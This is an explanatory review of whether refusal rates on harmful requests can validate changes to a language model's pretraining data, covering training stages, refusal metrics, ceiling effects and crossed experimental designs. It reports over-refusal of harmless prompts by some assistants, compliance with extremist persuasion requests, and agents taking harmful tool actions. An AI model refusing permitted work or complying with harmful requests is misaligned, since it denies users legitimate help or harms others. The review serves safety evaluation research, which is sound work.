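# Default Assistant Behavior as a Test of Pretraining Interventions

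## What does it mean to test a pretraining change by how often the assistant refuses?

Default assistant behavior is how a finished AI assistant responds to ordinary chat requests, when nobody has attacked it with trick prompts, trained it further or put it into a special scenario. One way to measure how safe that behavior is would be to send the assistant harmful requests and count the refusals. Some researchers use this count to test whether changing the text a model learns from at the very start of its training makes the model safer. The count is easy to obtain and understand, but it may be a poor test, because the model goes through a good deal more training before it becomes the finished assistant, and part of that training is meant to produce refusals.

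### The stages of training

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, developers adjust the model until it predicts well across an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge and ability comes from this stage. But a pretrained model has no fixed role yet. Given a request for a bomb recipe, it may continue with a recipe, an angry reply from another forum user, or a list of similar questions.

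Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected data. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages, so a model can be trained on assistant-like text before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Further training on long documents then produces the base model.

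Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example conversations. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), midtraining and SFT for the small model OLMo 2 1B use the same basic prediction loss, except that SFT applies it only to the assistant's side of the conversation. If the examples include declined requests, the model learns to decline. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, including 150,000 safety examples.

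Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes next in many recipes. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as a reference that limits how far the new model drifts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. For Olmo 3, a program does much of the checking, such as checking mathematical results. Both steps can change safety behavior even when that isn't their purpose. The safety score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct was 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call a fall in the refusal rate between two stages "refusal erosion".

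### Changing the text, or measuring the base model

A pretraining intervention is a deliberate change to the text a base model learns from. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful passages from web pages, keeping the useful facts but explaining why acting on them is dangerous. The most harmful passages became short dialogues in which someone makes a request and is refused with reasons. In one version, they also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, at about one token position in twenty, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such content. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when the altered text first appeared.

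Other interventions add text to the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well and mixed them in at about 1% of the tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into roughly a tenth of all documents.

A base-model measure is a score that researchers take on the base model to predict how the finished assistant will behave. Base models do not reliably hold a conversation, so researchers test them in other ways. Tice and colleagues assembled 4,174 scenarios in which an AI system chooses between an aligned and a misaligned action, and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned one, averaged over eight ways of formatting the question. They wanted to measure what they call the alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviors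 that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona. Sam and colleagues gave base models the opening of a harmful text and checked whether they continued it.

Anyone who changes the pretraining data or scores the base model needs to check the work against an outcome in the finished assistant, called the validation target. Refusal of harmful requests is the most convenient candidate.

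### How to compute a refusal rate

The calculation needs a set of prompts and a judge. Lu and colleagues define the refusal rate on a benchmark as the share of its prompts that the model declines. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, and let $r_i$ equal 1 if the model refuses prompt number $i$ and 0 if it does anything else. The refusal rate is then

$$R = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n}{n}$$

The harmful response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%. If an assistant receives 200 harmful requests, refuses 180, answers 12 harmfully and responds to the other 8 with a question or something useless, its refusal rate is 90% and its harmful response rate is 6%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats ambiguous replies this way, counting them in the denominator but never in the numerator.

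Names and counting rules vary between papers. Many papers report the harmful response rate as an "attack success rate", even on benchmarks that make harmful requests plainly, without any trick to get around refusal. Minder and colleagues sample five answers per request and count the attack as successful if any is harmful, which can only raise the rate compared with sampling one answer. Because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Sam and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort replies to everyday requests into four classes, from helpful compliance to full refusal, and counted both partial and full refusals as over-refusal.

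The simplest way to detect refusals is to search each reply for set phrases. Lu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if any of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", occurred in its first 300 characters. The alternative is to have another model classify each reply, using either a classifier built for the job (WildGuard is a common choice) or a general chatbot given written criteria.

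Phrase lists miss some refusals and wrongly flag other replies as refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a list of 31 phrases matched the human verdict on 77.5% of 200 replies and missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. A fine-tuned judge model matched the human verdict on 90% of replies, and GPT-4o on 94%. The phrase patterns in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) agreed with human readers 80% of the time and overcounted refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found 90.0% agreement with human annotators for phrase matching and 96.3% for WildGuard, but only on replies where the annotators agreed with one another. On the full set, WildGuard's agreement was 89.5%.

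An error that affects two models equally does little harm to a comparison between them. But if an intervention changes how a model phrases its refusals, counting them with a phrase list can make a difference in wording look like a difference in refusal rate. Lu and colleagues checked for this by comparing their list with WildGuard. The two agreed on 97 to 99% of replies, and the gap under study was 9.3 points with the list and 8.2 with WildGuard.

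### A controlled comparison, or a correlation across models

Researchers can use the refusal rate as a validation target in two quite different designs.

In a controlled comparison, models differ only in their pretraining data and then receive the same post-training. Lu and colleagues took one partly trained OLMo-2-1B model, at about 49 billion tokens, and continued training six copies of it on 500 million tokens each. The copies were trained on different text, which included two kinds of web page, prose about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, and synthetic educational material. All six then went through SFT on the same 100,000 examples and DPO on the same 60,000 pairs. A difference in refusal that holds up across repeated runs must come from the 500 million tokens, since nothing else systematically differs. The drawback is that these comparisons can take a lot of compute. Each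 of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much for them to repeat runs with different random seeds.

The other design correlates a base-model measure with assistant behavior across many existing models. A researcher can include dozens of them because other people have already paid for the training. But developers post-train differently, and one who trains hard for refusal can make an assistant built on an unpromising base model refuse more often than one built on a promising base model. The controlled comparison holds post-training constant, but in this design it varies and usually goes unmeasured, which adds noise to the correlation and can bias it.

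A correlation between base models and their assistants also requires variation in both. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested base and assistant versions of 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model predicted a coin flip that would decide whether a user asks for a harmless or a harmful task, and the score measured how far its prediction leaned toward the harmless task. Base models scored near zero at every size, with one mild exception, while most of the assistants leaned clearly toward the harmless task. Because the score barely varies among base models, it cannot predict much about differences among the assistants built from them.

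### The argument against refusal as a validation target

The argument has four steps, and each is a claim that evidence could overturn.

1. **Post-training largely decides whether an assistant refuses.** Lu and colleagues build this into their design, since their SFT data contain a refusal component, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the internal refusal mechanism as a fresh construction of post-training. The claim would fail if identical post-training regularly produced different refusal rates on different base models.
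2. **Most assistants score near the top.** Whether they do depends on the prompts as well as the models, since an assistant that declines every blunt request may still answer a subtle one.
3. **Little variation is therefore left for pretraining to explain.** If two assistants each refuse at least 97% of the prompts, their rates cannot differ by more than 3 points, whatever happened in pretraining.
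4. **A null result therefore says little.** Finding no difference is what one would expect whether or not the pretraining data mattered.

The first step alone can undermine a correlation across models, because differences in post-training can outweigh whatever the base models contributed. In a controlled comparison, both models receive the same post-training, so the gap between them may still be measurable even if post-training accounts for nearly all of their refusals. The problem in that design is the ceiling effect, where post-training pushes both models' refusal rates too close to 100% for a gap to show.

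Nguyen's study contains a small example of such a ceiling. When asked directly which of two tasks they would rather perform, six assistants chose the harmless one on all 1,200 scored items. Counting choices would therefore show no difference between pairs of tasks, but the probabilities behind the choices still varied and were correlated with the coin-flip tilt.

The argument also applies only to null results. If a controlled comparison finds a reliable difference in refusal rates despite the ceiling, that is good evidence that the pretraining data had an effect.

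### What a null result can mean

If a study finds no difference in refusal rates, the intervention may still have changed the model in a way that the refusal rate doesn't measure. After SFT, the refusal rates of Lu and colleagues' safety-text and web-text models were within about a point of each other, and a study that stopped there would have reported no effect. The same DPO then lowered refusal, averaged over three benchmarks, by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-text model.

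It is also possible that pretraining left no trace, because the dose was too small or because post-training erased it. When Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion, the gap in refusal lost during DPO shrank to about half a point, from 9.1 points in the model trained on 49 billion (on prompts from which they had not yet removed overlaps with the safety text). Even this result is evidence about only one kind of trace, and other tests of the same two models might have shown a difference.

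The study may also have been too small. At an intermediate 504 billion tokens, the gap was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, which is compatible with either a real effect or none. A study can have too few prompts or too few training runs, and the two problems have different remedies. With 100 prompts, a single reply moves the refusal rate by a whole point, and adding prompts fixes that. But more prompts can't show whether a second pair of models, trained on the same data from different random seeds, would differ in the same way. Tice and colleagues' error bars, for example, reflect eight variations of the prompt but not the variation between training runs.

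If a confidence interval covers both kinds of variation and excludes every difference large enough to matter, researchers can rule out the possibility that the study was too small to detect such a difference. They still can't tell whether the pretraining change left no trace or left one that the refusal test missed. To find out, they have to run a different test on the same models, as Lu and colleagues did when they trained their models further after SFT and measured how much less each one refused.

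## How much of an assistant's refusal comes from post-training?

The claim that post-training largely decides whether an assistant refuses can mean two things. It can mean that post-training accounts for most of an assistant's refusal rate, judged against its own base model, or that it accounts for most of the differences in refusal rate between assistants. Suppose every base model refused half of all harmful requests, and post-training then raised some to 80% and others to 99%. Pretraining would have contributed to every assistant's refusal rate but would explain none of the differences between them. Validating a pretraining intervention requires evidence about those differences, but most published evidence compares assistants with their own base models.

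### Changing the post-training

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, gives the models' ToxiGen scores before and after post-training. ToxiGen is a benchmark of toxic and hateful language about different groups of people, and a model's score is the percentage of its outputs that a classifier judged toxic. The scores show what post-training can do to differences between base models, though they don't measure refusal.

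| Model | Base model | Chat or instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| MPT 7B | 22.32 | 16.33 |

The toxicity rates of the four Llama 2 base models differ by up to 4.9 points, but those of their chat versions are within 0.02 points of one another. That gap is too small to rank the base models from the chat scores. Across developers, base toxicity is also a poor guide to toxicity after tuning. Falcon 7B had a lower rate than all four Llama 2 base models, yet its tuned version wrote toxic text far more often than any Llama 2 chat model.

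The gap between Falcon and MPT was 7.8 points before tuning and 8.4 points after. A difference between the base models may have persisted through tuning. But the two models had different developers with different recipes, so the later gap could also be a new one of about the same size.

Meta's team also trained six versions of a Llama 2 model on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness samples, adding a different share of about 100,000 safety samples to each, from none to all. As the safety data increased, a safety reward model (a model trained on human judgments to grade answers) gave the answers much better scores on average, and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappeared.

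*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) trained models on 20,000 general instructions with answers, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The harmful requests in these examples came from a collection that people had written to provoke a chatbot, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe replies, most of which were refusals. Adding a few hundred examples, about 3% of the training set, made the models substantially safer with little loss of ability. With too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The size of the safety improvement is less certain than its direction, because the model that graded the answers often scored helpful answers as harmful and so favored refusals.

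OpenAI has run a cleaner comparison on a more recent model. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two models with a setup similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The two had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and the rest of their post-training was also the same. One learned in the usual way either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The other earned a reward in reinforcement learning equal to

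$$r = h \times s$$

where $s$ grades how well the answer keeps to the safety policy and $h$ grades how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. Working instructions for a bomb earn nothing, because $s$ is 0. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because $h$ is low. The model does best when it leaves out the dangerous details and offers something useful instead.

Yuan and colleagues tested both models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. The second model was about as safe as the refusal-trained model on malicious prompts and safer on prompts with an unclear purpose. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a bare refusal gets a 1. Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, against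 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

Post-training alone can replace many flat refusals with partial help while safety stays the same or improves slightly. The measured drop in refusals would depend on the judge. Yuan and colleagues give an example from GPT-5, which had the same kind of safety training. When asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 apologizes, declines to give numbers, and then suggests safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. A judge that uses a list of refusal phrases would count this as a refusal, but one that looks for useful content might not. Two developers with equally safe assistants could therefore report quite different refusal rates.

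Post-training can instill other traits with similarly small changes. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in an SFT dataset and made new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in a DPO dataset. These changes made Llama 3.1 8B noticeably more formal, cheerful or overconfident, depending on the trait they targeted.

These experiments show that post-training can produce very different assistant behavior from the same base model, but they don't show how much the result would have changed if the same training had started from a different base model.

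### Refusal before post-training

Base models already refuse some harmful requests. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 such requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, in a format that labels the speakers as user and assistant. On average the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

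The researchers also compared the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations of the Qwen and Gemma base models made them refuse more often, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. This worked even when the direction came from the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in these two models. This is hard to reconcile with *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, which describes refusal as something post-training newly creates.

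One possible explanation is that the pretraining data for these base models already contained a lot of chatbot text. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT's refusals had begun to circulate on the web. Commenters on the post added that developers now shape pretraining data in ways that could have the same effect. The pretraining data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instructions with answers, as well as synthetic text from earlier Qwen models, and the Qwen 1.5 data may have been similar. Google filtered unsafe text out of the Gemma 2 data, which leaves fewer examples of anyone complying with a harmful request.

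But LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the requests, and its web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comments also report that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public text collection assembled well before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests.

Older base models refuse differently from newer ones. LLaMA 1 tended to give short, blunt refusals, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues steered LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction, it often responded that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing the direction stopped Qwen and Gemma from refusing, but not LLaMA 1. Chatbot text may therefore explain why newer base models refuse in the style of a chatbot, and perhaps why they share a mechanism with their chat versions, but it can't explain why older base models refuse at all. They may refuse because a base model continues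 the text it is given and, as one commenter observed, assistants often turn down harmful instructions. LLaMA 1 is also less capable than newer models, which could account for some of the difference.

For a test of a pretraining intervention, the main question is whether a base model that refuses more becomes an assistant that refuses more. Three base models, each with a different chat recipe, are too few to answer that. It doesn't matter much whether a base model learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts or from older text, because both are part of its pretraining data.

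### Refusals from outside the model

The test of Pythia also showed that a prompt can raise the refusal rate without any change to the model's weights. When the tester put a short introduction before the request, describing a chat with an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%, although many of its refusals were claims of incompetence.

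Developers put introductions of this kind, called system prompts, at the start of conversations in their products, where users usually can't see them. Meta's team found that a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" makes a model's answers safer. They then trained Llama 2 on answers it had given with such a line, so that it would respond the same way without one.

A product may also run separate classifiers that block a request before it reaches the model or withhold the answer afterwards. To a researcher testing the product, a blocked answer can look the same as a refusal by the model. Refusals caused by the system prompt or the classifiers are not evidence about pretraining. A researcher who runs an open model directly can leave out the classifiers and give every model the same system prompt, or none.

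### How to separate base models from recipes

To find out how much of the difference between assistants comes from their base models, researchers would need a crossed design. They would take several base models and several post-training recipes, apply every recipe to every base model, and repeat each combination with different random seeds. Let $y_{ijk}$ be the refusal rate of the assistant built from base model $i$ with recipe $j$ in run $k$. A simple model of the results is

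$$y_{ijk} = \mu + b_i + r_j + e_{ijk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average refusal rate over the whole grid, $b_i$ is how far base model $i$ raises or lowers it, $r_j$ does the same for recipe $j$, and $e_{ijk}$ is noise from the random seed and the limited number of prompts. If the three effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the total variance. The base model's share is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

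where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding effect.

Suppose the standard deviation of refusal rates is 2 points across base models, 10 points across post-training recipes, and 1 point across repeated runs. In this invented example, post-training largely determines how often an assistant refuses.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance | Share when recipes vary | Share with one recipe |
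|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 4 | 3.8% | 80% |
| Recipe | 10 | 100 | 95.2% | none |
| Noise | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 20% |

The share also limits how well any base-model measure can predict refusal. Such a measure depends only on the base model, so if recipes are independent of base models, it can correlate with the refusal rate only through $b$. Call the measure $m$ and the standard deviation of all the refusal rates $\sigma_y$. Then

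$$\text{corr}(m, y) = \text{corr}(m, b) \times \frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_y}$$

A perfect measure of $b$ would have a correlation of $\sigma_b / \sigma_y$ with $y$, which is the square root of the base model's share of the variance in $y$. This correlation is $2/\sqrt{105}$, or about 0.20, when recipes vary and $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, with a single recipe, even though the base models are the same in both cases.

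The shares depend on which models and recipes a study includes. If half of the recipes contain safety examples and half contain none, recipes will account for nearly all the variation in refusal. If all the recipes come from careful developers with similar aims, the base models' share could be much larger. The equation also assumes that a base model has the same effect under every recipe. That can't be true when refusal rates are close to 100%, because a strong recipe then leaves little room for base models to differ. A fuller version would add a term for each combination of base model and recipe.

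### Crossed experiments so far

The most complete crossed experiment on a related trait studied cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer because the question mentions an irrelevant number. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. They used three random seeds for each combination and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases.

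The researchers then checked whether the models' bias profiles formed tighter groups by base model or by dataset. Their main measure was the silhouette score, which is near 1 when every model is close to its own group and far from the others, and near 0 when the groups overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Biases that ran in opposite directions in the two original assistants mostly kept their direction when the researchers swapped the datasets. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had trained on two instruction datasets.

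Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their scores support that ranking, but the score for grouping by base model is only 0.104, close enough to 0 that even those groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and data, so the crossed design can't separate the effects of the two. The bigger obstacle to applying the result to refusal is that nobody designed Flan or Tulu-2 to change cognitive biases. Developers write safety data to change refusal, so post-training recipes should account for much more of the variation there.

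*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding. It compares pretrained and tuned models on biases triggered by a cue in the prompt, such as going along with a user's stated opinion. Most of the base models rarely showed these biases, and the study attributes them largely to alignment tuning. Both findings can be true, since this one is about how much bias models show and Itzhak and colleagues' is about how models differ. Tuning may bring out a bias that the base model hardly showed, while the base model still affects how strong the bias becomes.

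Bianchi and colleagues came close to a crossed design for safety. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, varying the amount of safety data in the same steps for each, and reported "very similar results across models". This suggests that the amount of safety data mattered more than the choice among these three base models, but they didn't calculate how much of the variance each factor explained.

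Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models on five sequences of DPO, with three random seeds for each combination. He measured whether the models, acting as agents with simulated tools, avoided harmful actions such as deleting important files when a user asks for more disk space. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained. The models had already been through their developers' post-training, so differences among them reflect both pretraining and that earlier post-training. The developers' safety training hadn't carried over to these tasks, on which all the open models he tested scored poorly. Post-training may largely determine how often an assistant refuses in chat but have much less influence on how it acts with tools.

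None of these experiments measures how much of the variance in chat refusal comes from the base model. It is reasonable to infer that post-training accounts for most of it, because small amounts of safety data have a strong effect, but the experiments don't establish this.

### Comparing developers, or keeping one recipe

In a comparison across developers, each base model usually comes with its own developer's recipe, so a researcher sees only the diagonal of the grid of base models and recipes and can't separate $b$ from $r$. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on topics such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all such requests without a jailbreak. This difference is too large for a ceiling effect to hide,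 but it can't be traced to pretraining because the companies differ in both their pretraining data and their post-training.

The limit of 0.20 also assumes that post-training recipes are independent of base models, which may not be true. A developer that filters its pretraining data carefully may also train heavily for refusal. A score that reflects the filtering would then predict refusal well across developers, perhaps with a correlation far above 0.20, even if the filtering had no effect on the finished assistant.

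Even if recipes were independent of base models, a study across developers would need about 200 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. With one recipe and a limit of 0.89, about seven base models are enough, although pretraining seven can still be expensive.

Comparing two base models is also more precise when both go through the same post-training recipe. Suppose one base model raises the refusal rate by 2 points and the other lowers it by 2. The expected gap is 4 points whether they share a recipe or each gets one picked at random. With a shared recipe, noise gives the gap a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With random recipes, the standard deviation is about 14. Repeating the post-training with new seeds reduces the noise further, but it doesn't remove chance variation from the pretraining runs, which is part of $b$.

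The dominance of post-training is therefore a serious objection to comparing base models from different developers by refusal rate, but not to an experiment that uses the same post-training recipe on every model, because the recipe's effect cancels out however large it is. The recipe must still preserve some of the differences between the base models, and the one Meta used on Llama 2 left almost none on ToxiGen. Pretraining can also affect how much safety data a recipe needs. Meta's team observed that models pretrained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. Two models that differ in this way could have the same refusal rate after training on a lot of safety data but different rates after training on a little.

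## How close to the ceiling are today's assistants?

Anthropic's recent models give a harmless response to about 98 to 99.8% of plainly harmful requests. Models from other developers vary more, and their refusal rates on questions about biological research span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. The ceiling therefore affects some tests of pretraining data much more than others.

### Anthropic's scores on harmful requests

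With each major new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. In one of the reported tests, the model receives single requests that break the company's usage policy. The score is the harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the harmful response rate.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran this test in six languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, it added Hindi and a category of requests about high-yield explosives, and generated a harder set of requests in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports those results. The table gives harmless response rates in percent.

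| Model | Opus 4.5 card, all languages | Opus 4.6 card, all languages | Opus 4.6 card, English only | Harder requests, English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 99.14 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.87 | 97.95 | 98.60 | 98.40 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.31 | 98.70 | 99.00 | 98.62 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.78 | 99.69 | 99.48 | 99.28 |
| Opus 4.6 | not reported | 99.64 | 99.11 | 99.18 |

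Assistants still differ even this close to 100%. On the Opus 4.6 card, Sonnet 4.5 responded harmfully to 2.05% of the requests, more than six times the 0.31% rate for Opus 4.5. Anthropic can measure such small gaps because it uses thousands of prompts, which keeps its margins of error to about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

The choice of prompts also matters at this level. Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 0.92 points from one card to the next, although the model was the same. Adding Hindi can't explain the whole fall, because the English score fell too, from 99.31% to 98.60%. The new requests about explosives are a more likely cause. A one-point gap between near-perfect scores from different reports may reflect the prompts rather than the models.

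Later models seem to have stayed near the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the model's results on harmful requests and related safety tests as generally equal to or better than those of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that harmless response rates remained high. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt further improved the handling of harmful requests, so the model without them still had some room to improve.

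### What harder requests showed

Anthropic calls its ordinary single-turn tests saturated, meaning recent models score nearly perfectly on them. It still uses them to notice when a new model is clearly worse, but acknowledges that saturation makes them less useful for finding changes in behavior. A study of pretraining data depends on finding such changes.

For Opus 4.6, the company therefore tried harder prompts. It generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts for each of 14 policy areas, or 140,000 in total. The ordinary set has 6,000 handwritten prompts. It then reworded the harmful requests to make their purpose less obvious. In one example about trafficking, the new version no longer mentioned sex work and asked about offering people housing and jobs.

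The rewording made little difference. In English, the four models scored between 98.60% and 99.48% on the ordinary requests and between 98.40% and 99.28% on the harder ones, a spread of 0.88 points in both cases. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the harder set, perhaps because that set contained no requests about explosives. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points, a statistically significant difference with 70,000 harmful prompts. But when Anthropic examined the answers, it saw no meaningful difference in safety.

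The harder harmless prompts separated the models much better. Anthropic had made them by adding academic framing and long justifications to innocent questions. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of them and Haiku 4.5 refused 6.01%, although both had refused less than 0.3% of the ordinary harmless prompts. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04%, although it had been within a point of Sonnet 4.5 on the harder harmful requests. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed backstory as a possible attempt to look legitimate. For example, when a medical student gave a long explanation and then asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, Sonnet 4.5 declined and Opus 4.6 answered.

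Longer conversations can also reveal differences that don't show up in single requests. Anthropic compared Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 in automated conversations of up to 15 turns. Their single-turn scores differed by 0.64 points, but in conversations about deadly weapons Opus 4.1 failed 22% of the time and Opus 4.5 failed 5%. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed no significant difference in any of the ten risk areas that Anthropic tested this way.

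### The HELM Safety audit

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, covers models from many developers. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited its results as of June 2026 for 81 of its 87 models, excluding the rest because their data were incomplete. The models range from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and include small open models such as Mistral 7B.

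Four of the leaderboard's datasets plausibly test whether a model declines harmful requests. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade every answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top grade. Almost every model still passed almost every item on three of the datasets (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. The average on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

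High scores on blunt requests therefore aren't limited to the newest or largest assistants. But an average of 92% leaves more room for improvement than Anthropic's 99%, and a few of the models in that average may do much worse than the rest.

HarmBench still separates the models in this group. The 33 open-weight models passed 50.7% of its items on average, and the 48 available only through their developers' services passed 77.6%. Anthropic's 11 models averaged 88.9% and OpenAI's 21 averaged 86.6%, though both averages include models from 2024 or earlier.

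A researcher who wants to avoid the ceiling might therefore turn to HarmBench, but it's less clear what its score measures. If one tendency to refuse harmful requests lay behind it, a single number for each model should be enough to predict which items that model passes. Stewart and colleagues tested this with item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analyzing examinations. In a simple version, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

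$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability to refuse, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from models below it. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. If several traits matter, each model needs a separate ability for each one.

The researchers fitted versions with different numbers of traits to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the other 20%, for five different splits. They measured the error with log-loss, which is lower for better predictions and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The best version with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with three traits reduced it to 0.258, with one trait each for the 199 direct requests, the 99 requests placed in a longer context, and the 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A version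 with seven traits, one for each subject area, did hardly better, at 0.255. Stewart and colleagues conclude that HarmBench, as HELM Safety scores it, measures more than a single tendency to refuse.

Much of the evidence for separate traits seems to come from the copyright items. The trait for direct requests correlated at 0.785 with the trait for requests in context, but only at 0.451 with the trait for copyright. When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating the two remaining kinds of request still improved the predictions in all five splits, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. They caution that this doesn't prove that the two traits are distinct. For dangerous requests alone, a single scale may be a reasonable approximation.

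HarmBench's copyright items are a particular problem for research on pretraining. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized during training. Removing copyrighted books from the pretraining data could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score without making it more likely to refuse.

They also checked whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated ability passed the same items. The two companies' models differed on 13 of 398 items. Estimating a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request reduced this to one item. That fits the idea that the single score mixes different behaviors, but it is weaker evidence than the prediction test, because the check covered only 32 models and the separate ability estimates can absorb real differences between the two companies' models.

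### Wide differences on biology prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6% on the same set of biology prompts. It tested 18 frontier models (those among the most capable available), plus Llama 3.3 70B for comparison. Most assistants in this study are far from a common ceiling. But unlike ordinary harmful requests, the main prompts ask for help with tasks that a legitimate researcher might have.

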